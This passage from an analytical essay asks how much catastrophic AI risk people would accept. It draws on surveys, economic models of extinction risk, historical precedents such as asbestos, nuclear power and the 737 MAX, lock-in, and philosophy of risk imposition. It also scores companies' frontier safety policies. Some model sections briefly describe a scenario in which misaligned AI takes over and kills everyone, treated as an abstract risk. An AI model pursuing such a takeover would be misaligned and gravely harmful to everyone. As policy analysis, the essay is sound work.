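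Experienced professionals may be vulnerable too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covers four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so different patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. If AI did cause it, a clinic that switched the system off would find fewer growths than if it had never used AI. Its doctors would depend on AI for part of a skill they used to have, even if none of them had decided to trust it.

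## How much catastrophic risk would people accept for AI's benefits?

When a doctor who has lost some skill misses a growth, one patient suffers. Some researchers have asked how much risk people would accept of a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity, or everyone. Nobody has knowingly faced this choice, so there is no behaviour to study. The evidence comes from surveys and from economic models that calculate how much risk a self-interested person should take. The calculated risks are mostly far higher than those people say they would accept.

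### The Australian survey

In 2025, 933 Australians were given some of these choices in the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA). The table shows the main results, as reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026).

| View | Share of Australians |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% |
| Would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% |
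| Would support a 50-year delay | More than half |
| Would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half |
| Government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation | 72% |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 74% |
| Trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe | 23% |

These are paraphrases of the questions, and some of the answers could depend on the exact wording. For example, a "catastrophe" might kill thousands of people or everyone, and a person could sensibly accept a 1% risk of the first but not of the second.

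The question about delay also leaves unclear how much people think they would lose by waiting. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure her disease would lose a great deal in a ten-year delay, while someone who expects it to take her job would lose nothing and may welcome the delay. The second person's support for a delay is little evidence of how she would trade safety against benefits, because she doesn't see any benefits. The question about climate change and longer life is better in this respect because it has people suppose that they would get specific benefits, and half of Australians still refused.

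Few people know how safe commercial aviation is, so the 94% probably weren't asking for a specific level of safety. They may have wanted AI to be very safe, or to have safeguards like those in aviation, such as licensed pilots, certified aircraft and independent crash investigations. Noetel reports that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more if it had comparable safeguards, including mandatory testing and independent audits.

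### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel quantified the aviation answer using a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight, which is about 1 in 30 million and adds up to about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He wrote that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day, and that AI experts consider it 30,000 times riskier.

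He didn't show his working, but it is possible to get close to both figures. His range of 2% to 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 matches a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave AI a 2% chance of causing one and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people and extinction kills 8 billion, the superforecasters' numbers imply

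(2% − 0.38%) × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 43 million expected deaths.

Spread over 75 years, this is about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the number in aviation. The experts' numbers give about 4.2 million a year, or 28,000 times the aviation number.

About 70% of the superforecasters' total comes from the 0.38% chance they gave to extinction. If they had given the same 2% chance to a catastrophe but ruled out extinction, their estimates would make AI only about 1,400 times as deadly as flying. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.38% chance of extinction from a 0.1% chance, because no forecaster has had feedback on such a question.

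Flying is also an extremely safe activity to compare AI with. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI would kill, on average, about half as many people a year as road traffic does worldwide. Each person's average risk would be about 1 in 14,000 a year, which is lower than an American's risk of dying on the roads and slightly below HSE's limit for a member of the public. An advocate of AI could therefore use the same forecasts to argue that people already accept a greater risk from road traffic.

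That argument would be misleading too, because road deaths happen a few at a time and everyone else carries on. The 580,000 deaths a year from AI are an average over possible futures. In most, AI causes no catastrophe, and in a few it kills hundreds of millions of people or everyone. A more relevant comparison is HSE's suggested limit for harm to society, which is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of something like the Thames flooding London. A 2% chance over 75 years is about 1 in 3,800 per year, which is below that limit, but the disaster would be many thousands of times larger.

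In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey was biased towards alarming answers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that the median would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% of participants had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question. This reply addresses possible bias from participants who quit partway through, but not from researchers who ignored the invitation.

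Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk when they could describe their worries in their own words, although a larger group worried about controlling future systems. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about how governments and companies are using it now.

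### How do answers change with the question?

Rethink Priorities (2023) found that Americans seemed far more worried about extinction when they had to give a number. On a scale of words, an estimated 66% said that extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In a later poll, which asked for the percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15%, the mean 26% and the most common answer about 1%. If opinion hadn't changed much in between, at least 16% of Americans would both call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a chance of 15% or more:

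66% + 50% − 100% = 16%.

Many of these people probably had no particular number in mind, since it would be surprising if so many thought a 15% chance of extinction was nothing to worry about. The Australians who wanted to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% may likewise have taken in only that a delay would make AI much safer. A survey could test this by offering some people a cut from 5% to 0.5% and others a cut from 0.5% to 0.05%. If support were the same, the numbers would have had little effect on people's answers.

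The answers people can choose from also affect the results. In a survey of 2,010 Australians for the Minderoo Foundation (2026), respondents preferred a "balanced" approach to regulating AI, but 69% chose strict rules when they had to choose between strict and minimal ones. SARA's respondents also had to pick a side on regulation, so some of the 72% who put managing risks first might have chosen a middle course if offered one. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), respondents were asked directly about extinction, and 25% saw a risk of it within 20 years. People who think extinction is unlikely can still refuse to accept even a small risk of it.

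Some surveys ask whether developers should have to prove that AI is safe before they build it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Taken literally, a demand for proof rules out any risk, but people also expect proof that medicines are safe and still take ones with known side effects. Some of the 64% may have meant that a regulator should check the evidence and approve the AI, as regulators do for new drugs and aircraft.

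### How much risk should a self-interested person take?

Economists approach the question by comparing what a person would gain if AI went well with what she would lose if it killed her. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) makes this comparison for AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction.

He starts with the value of a year of life. American regulators will typically spend about $10 million to prevent one death. If the person saved has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

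Suppose that AI either doubles everyone's consumption for good or kills everyone at once. We can set today's consumption at 1 and the value of being dead at 0. We also need to know how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same amount, and a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 6 + ln *c*. Taking the gamble is then exactly as good as refusing it when

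(1 − *p*) × (6 + ln 2) = 6,

where *p* is the chance of extinction. This gives *p* = 1 − 6 ÷ 6.69, or about 10%.

A person with a risk aversion of 2 gains half as much from each doubling of consumption as from the one before. A year of her life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is again 6 today but only 6.5 after consumption doubles. The highest risk she should accept for that doubling is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.5, or about 8%. However rich AI makes her, a year of her life is never worth more than 7, so she should never accept a risk above 1 − 6 ÷ 7, or about 14%.

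| Consumption rises to | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | 14% |

The two people nearly agree about a single doubling but disagree completely about enormous wealth. Surveys and experiments can't show which of them is more realistic, because nobody has ever lived in a society where everyone is 100 times richer than today's average American.

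The disagreement also affects how long society should keep taking the risk. In Jones's first model, which Markus' Academy (2023) summarises, society chooses how many years to use a dangerous form of AI. Suppose this AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption (10% ÷ 1%). With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction has been 4%.

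Longer lives change the result more than money does. A person with 40 years left who would get 20 more should accept any risk up to

1 − 40 ÷ 60 = 33%,

even if she got no richer. This is close to the choice that SARA offered, except that SARA also offered to solve climate change, and half of Australians refused at 1%.

In the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones also considered how much society should spend on reducing the danger. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than an average American's yearly income. Someone can therefore accept a 10% risk from AI in return for a doubling of consumption and still be furious if its developers could have cut the risk to 5% at modest cost and didn't. HSE's rule for nuclear power stations required roughly this kind of risk reduction.

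### Why does another model allow almost no risk?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of reasoning but find a much lower acceptable risk. In their model, people can stay in charge of an economy that grows by 1.75% a year, or AI can take over. If the AI's goals match human welfare, consumption grows by 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and future welfare discounted by 3% a year, a planner acting for humanity should accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction.

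Most of the gap between this and Jones's figures comes from the value of a year of life. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, life is worth nothing to someone who has only just enough to survive, and everything above that minimum gives it value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would fit an American who spends $47,000 a year and could survive on one dollar. If *C* is this multiple and θ is risk aversion, a year of life is worth

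(*C*^(θ−1) − 1) ÷ (θ − 1)

years of consumption. With a risk aversion of 1.5 that comes to about 430 years, compared with six in Jones's calculation. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk in their model | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
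|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

People's behaviour on the roads is hard to square with the higher value. An average American has about a 1 in 9,300 chance of dying in traffic each year. If she has 40 years left and each is worth 430 years of consumption, that risk costs her the equivalent of

40 × 430 ÷ 9,300 ≈ 1.8 years of consumption,

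so she should be willing to give up everything she has each year to avoid traffic. At Jones's value the risk costs her about 2.6% of a year's consumption, which is much easier to believe of someone who drives to work. As a description of the risks people take with their own lives, the 0.28% limit is far too low.

Growiec and Prettner do have a reason to be stricter about extinction, though. If one person dies in a crash, her children and neighbours live on, but nobody survives extinction to rebuild. They cite work on evolution that suggests people should be more averse to a danger that strikes everyone at once than to an equal danger that strikes people separately. This is a good reason to set the limit below Jones's, but it doesn't establish how far below, and the 0.28% figure doesn't come from it. They also say that applying this type of utility function to extinction is "uncharted territory".

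Their model also includes the possibility that AI might serve people well at first and kill them later, which a one-off gamble leaves out. If an AI takeover were certain to end in extinction, their planner would accept it only if humanity had at least 196 years left. Everyone alive today would be dead by then, so a purely selfish person might accept a much earlier extinction.

### Is AI more like Russian roulette or surgery?

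The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that refusing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is also dangerous, because everyone alive today will die of something, usually a disease of old age. If superintelligence could cure ageing, building it would be more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

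Put simply, suppose a person has 40 years left without AI. If she stopped ageing and kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, she could expect to live for about 1,400 years. To maximise her expected years of life, she should take the gamble unless the chance of extinction is above

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%.

The result assumes that she values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If she discounts future years by 3% annually, as Growiec and Prettner do, the limit falls to about 30%. Bostrom also considers discounting and diminishing returns from extra years, and still finds that high risks are often worth taking. But all these calculations assume that superintelligence would deliver the cure and that people wouldn't find one without it.

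Bostrom also considers waiting until AI is safer, the choice SARA offered. He sees a downside to delay, because people die while they wait. About 7% of the people alive today will die within ten years. The table shows a person's approximate chance of living to benefit from safe AI, assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone. The 20-year-old and the 75-year-old in the table are Australian.

| | Develop now (5% risk) | Wait ten years (0.5% risk) |
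|---|---|---|
| Average person in the world | 95% | 92% |
| Aged 20 | 95% | 99% |
| Aged 75 | 95% | 75% |

By this measure the average person should narrowly prefer to go ahead, a 20-year-old should wait, and a 75-year-old should be impatient. A 50-year delay would be a disaster for the nearly half of people alive today who would die before it ended. Yet 80% of Australians supported the ten-year delay, and most supported the 50-year one. Roy Morgan also found that older Australians are more sceptical of AI than younger ones, although on Bostrom's reasoning they have the most to gain. These findings suggest that hardly anyone thinks of AI as a cure for ageing.

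Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. A person who cares whether there are people in 300 years will think cutting the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points is well worth a ten-year wait. The calculation is still useful as a test of pure self-interest, and it shows that someone who supports a very long delay is either thinking of other people or doesn't expect AI to extend her life.

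In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it, when safety research might achieve the most. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends Jones's work, also looks at pauses. After finding an error in his original code, Houlden reported in August 2025 that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

### Why do the models and the surveys disagree?

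Jones's calculation promises a person that her consumption will double if she survives. Real people have no such promise. If she thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the gains will reach her, and her utility is logarithmic, the highest risk she should accept falls from 10% to

1 − 6 ÷ (6 + 0.1 × ln 2) ≈ 1.1%.

Refusing a 1% risk is then almost the best choice under the model. Such doubts are probably common, since few Australians trust technology companies to make AI safe and most Americans have little confidence in them either. SARA described what people would get in return for the 1% risk, but someone who distrusts the companies may not have believed it, even for the sake of argument.

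People may also care about more than their own lives. Suppose a woman values the survival of everyone else, including her children and people not yet born, ten times as much as her own. Her loss from extinction would then be 66 instead of 6, and she should accept only about a 1% risk of it in return for a guaranteed doubling of consumption. Jones deliberately left this out to see what selfish people would do, but people answering a survey may still think about their children.

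The source of the danger may also matter. If people see AI as something meant to help them, they may be as averse to a risk from it as Koehler and Gershoff's participants were to the airbag. No study has tested this with a risk of extinction.

Survey respondents also don't have to give anything up, so their answers may exaggerate how much they would sacrifice for safety. But the models have a weakness too, because they derive their value of life from choices about small risks. Workers might want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and economists infer from many such choices a value of $10 million per life. Extending this to a 1 in 10 chance of death requires an assumption about how people value great wealth, which workers' wages can't confirm. Many people who would take the slightly more dangerous job would probably refuse a 1 in 10 chance of dying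 tomorrow in return for double pay for life, even if nobody else were at risk.

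## Does living with a risk show that people agreed to it?

The argument from comparison treats risks that people already live with as risks that they agreed to. Its choice of examples is a problem because dogs, pacemakers, cars and other people are all things that society kept. Hydrogen airships and lawn darts also killed people, but they are missing from the list because people gave them up.

Suppose a society tries ten dangerous technologies and abandons six. Someone who looks only at the four it kept will find that people accepted the danger every time, although they accepted it only 40% of the time. To predict what people would do about AI, we also need to know why they rejected the other six.

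### When does tolerance end?

Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors on 15 April 2023, although nuclear power kills very few people for the energy it produces. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly from air pollution. German reactors produced about 140 terawatt-hours in 2010. At these rates, generating that much electricity would cause about four deaths with nuclear power and 3,500 with coal.

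Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 1975, protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, and the plant was never built. The government agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the exit in 2010. Within days of the accident, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. Parliament then voted 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the end of 2022.

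The accident in Japan had not made German reactors more dangerous, but Merkel said it had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in such a technically advanced country. Germans also had reasons to object that death rates don't measure, such as radioactive waste and the possibility of having to evacuate a large area. Still, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because fossil fuel power stations replaced much of the lost output.

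By the time Germany's last reactors closed, Russia had invaded Ukraine and energy had become much more expensive. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD the month they closed, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Tolerance of nuclear power seems to have depended on how frightening an accident looked and how much it would cost to do without the reactors, and very little on the number of deaths.

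People put up with asbestos for much longer, though it was far deadlier. In 1930, a British government report found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers, and rules to control factory dust followed. By 1960, researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining. Yet Britain banned blue and brown asbestos only in 1985, and white asbestos only in 1999. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so it was still killing about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s.

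Asbestos stayed in use for almost 70 years after officials knew that it harmed workers, many of whom knew much less. In 1935, the president of one American asbestos company wrote to a lawyer at another that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. Workers can't agree to a danger that their employers hide from them. Even after the danger became widely known, people kept using asbestos because it was cheap and resisted fire, and because its victims died one at a time, long after anyone could have helped them.

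Regulators acted much faster on the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 on 10 March 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor had led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the United States did so two days later.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Passengers who boarded a 737 MAX that winter had not agreed to this risk, because the agency had not published its estimate.

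American regulators cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to let pilots override it more easily. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. Grounding the MAX cost a lot of money, but people could still fly because most airlines had other planes. People tolerated the MAX again after engineers identified the fault and regulators outside the company checked the repair.

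### How can a technology remove the option to refuse?

Airlines could do without the 737 MAX for 20 months, but few could have grounded every plane with a computer in it. The more people build around a technology, the harder it is to refuse. The result is lock-in, where even people who wish they had never started using the technology find it hard to stop. The invented figures in the table show how this can happen without anyone being forced.

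| Daily travel time | By bus | By car |
|---|---|---|
| Town where most people take the bus | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Town where most people drive | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |

In a town where most people take the bus, a household that buys a car saves ten minutes a day. But as more households buy cars, traffic slows the buses, the bus company cuts routes, and shops move to the edge of town. Eventually almost everyone spends an hour a day driving, 20 minutes more than they used to spend on the bus. Nobody can get the old journey back by giving up their own car, because the remaining buses would take them two hours a day.

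Every purchase in this example was voluntary, yet everyone would prefer the town they started with. If the residents learned that cars were twice as dangerous as they had thought, most would still drive to work the next day. In a real town, cars may have brought benefits that no bus could match, and people may be glad of the change. But their driving doesn't show whether they are glad, because they would drive either way.

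David Collingridge described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change or refuse it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Asbestos is a good example. Many British buildings still contain it, and the usual advice is to leave it alone if it is in good condition, because removing it can release its fibres.

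AI could lead to lock-in by reducing staff. For example, 40 pharmacists at a hospital might check 4,000 drug orders a day. If the hospital introduced an AI system that did most of the checking, and over several years let the number of pharmacists fall to ten, those ten could check only 1,000 orders a day without the system. If one in every 1,000 unchecked orders would kill someone, switching off the system would cause about three deaths a day until the hospital could hire and train new staff.

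So a hospital that wanted to minimise deaths would keep a system that killed two patients a day, but would have switched off the same system at once when it still had 40 pharmacists. It now tolerates far more deaths, though nobody there has become more willing to accept them. An outsider who saw only that the hospital kept using the system might conclude its managers were satisfied with it.

Competition could make this hard to avoid. A hospital that kept all 40 pharmacists would have higher costs than its rivals, and insurers might send patients elsewhere. If few hospitals hired pharmacists, fewer students would train for the job, and a hospital that tried to hire pharmacists again would struggle to find any. Patients would have had no part in these decisions.

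The hospital could avoid this by keeping 25 pharmacists and practising working without the system several times a year, as pilots practise flying by hand. It would be paying those salaries partly to keep the ability to refuse, as people pay for insurance. Most businesses still spend little on AI, so many of them could probably keep this ability now for much less than restoring it later would cost.

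### When may people impose a risk on others?

Like pedestrians near a busy road, the hospital's patients face a risk that other people choose for them. Philosophers call this imposing a risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's work to stress that a risk always involves somebody who takes, runs or imposes it. It makes a moral difference whether a man trying to get rich risks his own life or somebody else's.

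Almost everything people do puts someone else at a slight risk, which is a problem for the natural idea that people have a right not to be put at risk without their consent. A woman who drives through a town could kill any of its residents, and a man who makes toast could start a fire that kills his neighbours. Hansson points out that if everyone had to consent, you could forbid me to drive and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, who surveyed the debate in 2012, call this the problem of paralysis.

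An obvious solution is for the right to cover only serious risks. Thomson considered a right against high risks of harm, which would forbid playing Russian roulette on a stranger but allow making toast. Robert Nozick had already noticed a problem with setting a minimum. Theories of rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size for a harm, it's hard to see what would justify a minimum probability.

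Small risks also add up. If each of 30,000 drivers exposes a pedestrian to a 1 in a billion chance of death per year, her total risk is about 1 in 33,000, roughly the average risk of dying on British roads. A limit on the risk from each driver would not protect her, because every driver is already well below any sensible limit.

Another approach is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, rather than what they have agreed to. Hansson doubts that this gives an answer, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. In Jones's calculations, for example, people who value extra wealth differently should accept very different chances of extinction from AI, so they would be unlikely to agree to the same risk.

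Hansson objects to the rule that a risk is allowable whenever its total benefits to everyone outweigh its total harms. He gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released. Under the rule, the manager should send the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do that to one person.

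He therefore starts with a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. The table lists the conditions he considers, each of which avoids a problem with the one above it.

| Others may put a person at risk only if | Problem |
|---|---|
| The total benefits outweigh the risk | One person may bear the danger while someone else gets the benefit |
| She herself gains more than she risks | This would forbid most driving, since she gains nothing from most strangers' trips |
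| She gains more than she risks, or everyone runs the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | This allows driving, but people can't exchange one kind of risk for another |
| The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than outside society |
| That system is also fair | Hansson's preliminary proposal, which still needs working out in detail |

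Two people can exchange different risks, each bearing one for the other's benefit. For example, a woman lives near a factory whose fumes put her at slight risk. She never uses its product, but a man far away does. He bears a risk from a factory near him, which makes something she uses. Hansson thinks this exchange can be acceptable even though neither of them gains from the factory nearby.

Road traffic might pass his test in some places and fail it in others. A child who walks to school benefits from ambulances and from food that arrives by lorry, so she may well gain from the system as a whole. It is less likely to be fair to her if fast traffic runs past her house mainly to save time for people in richer districts. Similarly, someone who loses her job to AI and can't afford the treatments it makes possible would have a strong complaint about also being exposed to its risks.

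In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm adds to these conditions, proposing that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that goes beyond what anyone could realistically repair. This would allow much ordinary business, where a court can order the person responsible to repair the harm. It would be much harder to satisfy for a system that could damage a whole country's power grid.

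John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk is presumptively wrong even if nobody gets hurt, because it takes away safe options. According to the legal review site Jotwell, he considers risk alone, without any injury or any fear the victim might feel. If someone buries mines in a field, people who cross it unharmed have still lost the chance to cross it safely. On this view, a developer who put other people's lives at great risk would have wronged them even if no one was harmed. Lock-in would also be objectionable in itself, since it too removes safe options.

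Hansson's proposal leaves open who should judge whether a system is fair and works to everyone's advantage. The people who profit from a risk are poorly placed to judge this, which is a good reason to give those exposed a say. A vote does this without giving each person a veto. The Cincinnati residents who wanted slower cars in 1923 were outvoted and didn't consent to the result, but they could argue their case and try again.

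### Who sets the limits for AI?

Public authorities have set numerical limits for nuclear power. In Britain, HSE published its limits for comment before revising them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, after public workshops and several years of discussion. One goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying quickly in an accident. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal came to

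0.1% × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 2 million per year.

Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that, without one, AI developers have taken over life-and-death decisions that belong to democratic institutions. They appeal to Starr, who thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. They are mainly concerned with military AI, where they fear that talk of an arms race with China will be used to excuse lower standards.

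Their account makes the history of nuclear safety look somewhat more democratic than it was. Starr himself proposed an upper limit for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, based on the risks of everyday life. Unelected officials wrote the British and American figures, and few ordinary citizens can have commented on them. But these officials answered to elected governments, did not profit from the power stations, and published numbers that outsiders could criticise.

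AI developers have mostly written their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the policies that 12 companies published, after a 2024 summit in Seoul, for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each policy against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the policy doesn't address a criterion, 10% that it barely does, and 50% that it covers it moderately well.

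| Company | Overall score | Describes the harm it will not accept | Gives a probability | Consults the public or regulators on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
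| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Eleven of the 12 companies scored zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. The other, Google DeepMind, scored 10% for saying it would draw on relevant research and information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. No company explained why its tolerance for risk should differ from other industries' norms.

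Some companies do say what harm they have in mind. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But neither company says how likely such harm would have to be before it considers the risk too high. Under OpenAI's definition, a 10% chance of thousands of deaths and a 1 in a billion chance are both risks of severe harm. HSE's limits are probabilities, so they distinguish between the two.

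Some of the companies' standards also depend on what their rivals do. In the version of its policy that Stelling and her colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had built similarly dangerous AI without them, since its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause. A nuclear operator in Britain can't exceed HSE's limit even if another plant is more dangerous.

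These scores cover only what companies put in their policies, so a company may consult more widely than its score suggests. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for how a chatbot should behave, but it didn't ask them how much catastrophic risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 with its policy. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they assessed, and the new one, released in February 2026, moves away from promises that the company would pause on its own.

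Developers could reply that nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers estimate the chance of a pump failing, so a precise limit would only look scientific. That is a fair defence of the low scores for giving a probability, but it doesn't explain the zeros for consultation. A company can ask people how much risk they would accept without knowing how much risk there is. SARA's researchers asked such questions in Australia.

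New laws only partly change who decides. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million if they break it, but developers still write the limits in that policy themselves. The European Union's code of practice has its own criteria for what such policies should contain.

### Is continued use evidence of agreement?

A defender of the comparison can reply that consent doesn't have to be explicit. On this view, people know that cars, dogs and doctors sometimes kill, and the fact that they keep relying on them is some evidence that they agree to the risk. John Locke made a similar argument about government in 1689. He thought that anyone who enjoyed a country's protection tacitly consented to its laws, even by travelling freely on its highways.

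In 1748, David Hume described a man who is carried onto a ship while asleep and wakes up at sea. Hume thought it would be absurd to say that the man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. A pacemaker patient who has no other treatment is in a similar position, although she did choose to have the device implanted.

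Both of them have a point, and how much continued use shows depends on how many people would stop if they disapproved. Suppose that, before looking at a woman's behaviour, we think it equally likely that she accepts a risk and that she doesn't. If she continues to use the technology, the chance that she accepts the risk becomes

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of people who would continue if they accepted the risk, and *b* is the share who would continue if they didn't.

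When stopping is easy, a user might have a 95% chance of continuing if she accepts the risk (*a*) and only a 20% chance if she doesn't (*b*). Her continued use then raises the chance that she accepts the risk from 50% to 83%. When she depends on the technology, *a* might be 99% and *b* 95%, so her continued use raises that chance from 50% to only 51%. The defender is right that continued use is some evidence of acceptance in both cases, but it is very weak evidence in the second.

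When the 737 MAX returned to service, several American airlines let nervous customers switch to another flight for free. By this test, a passenger who had read about the crashes, knew about the offer and stayed on her flight probably accepted the risk. A passenger who never checked what plane she was on gave much weaker evidence of accepting it, and she was probably more typical.

Continued use of AI would best show that people accept its risks if they understand the dangers and can easily refuse. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes and keeps using one for recipes meets both conditions. A nurse whose hospital can no longer check drug orders without AI can't easily refuse, even if she understands the dangers. For a person who has never used AI but could die in an accident it causes, there is no continued use to judge by, so the only way to find out whether she agrees is to ask her.

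## Which differences between AI and the familiar cases matter?

People deciding whether to accept the risks of AI will probably start from risks they already know. How useful those comparisons are depends on the kind of AI they have in mind. The table compares the familiar cases with the AI systems of 2026 and with powerful future AI. The last column is partly guesswork, because nobody has built such systems yet.

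| | Dogs | Pacemakers | Cars | Other people | Present AI | Powerful future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible harm | A few deaths | The wearer's death, or many if a design is faulty | Usually a few deaths | Billions of deaths, in a nuclear war | Uncertain, but includes serious cyberattacks | Possibly everyone's death |
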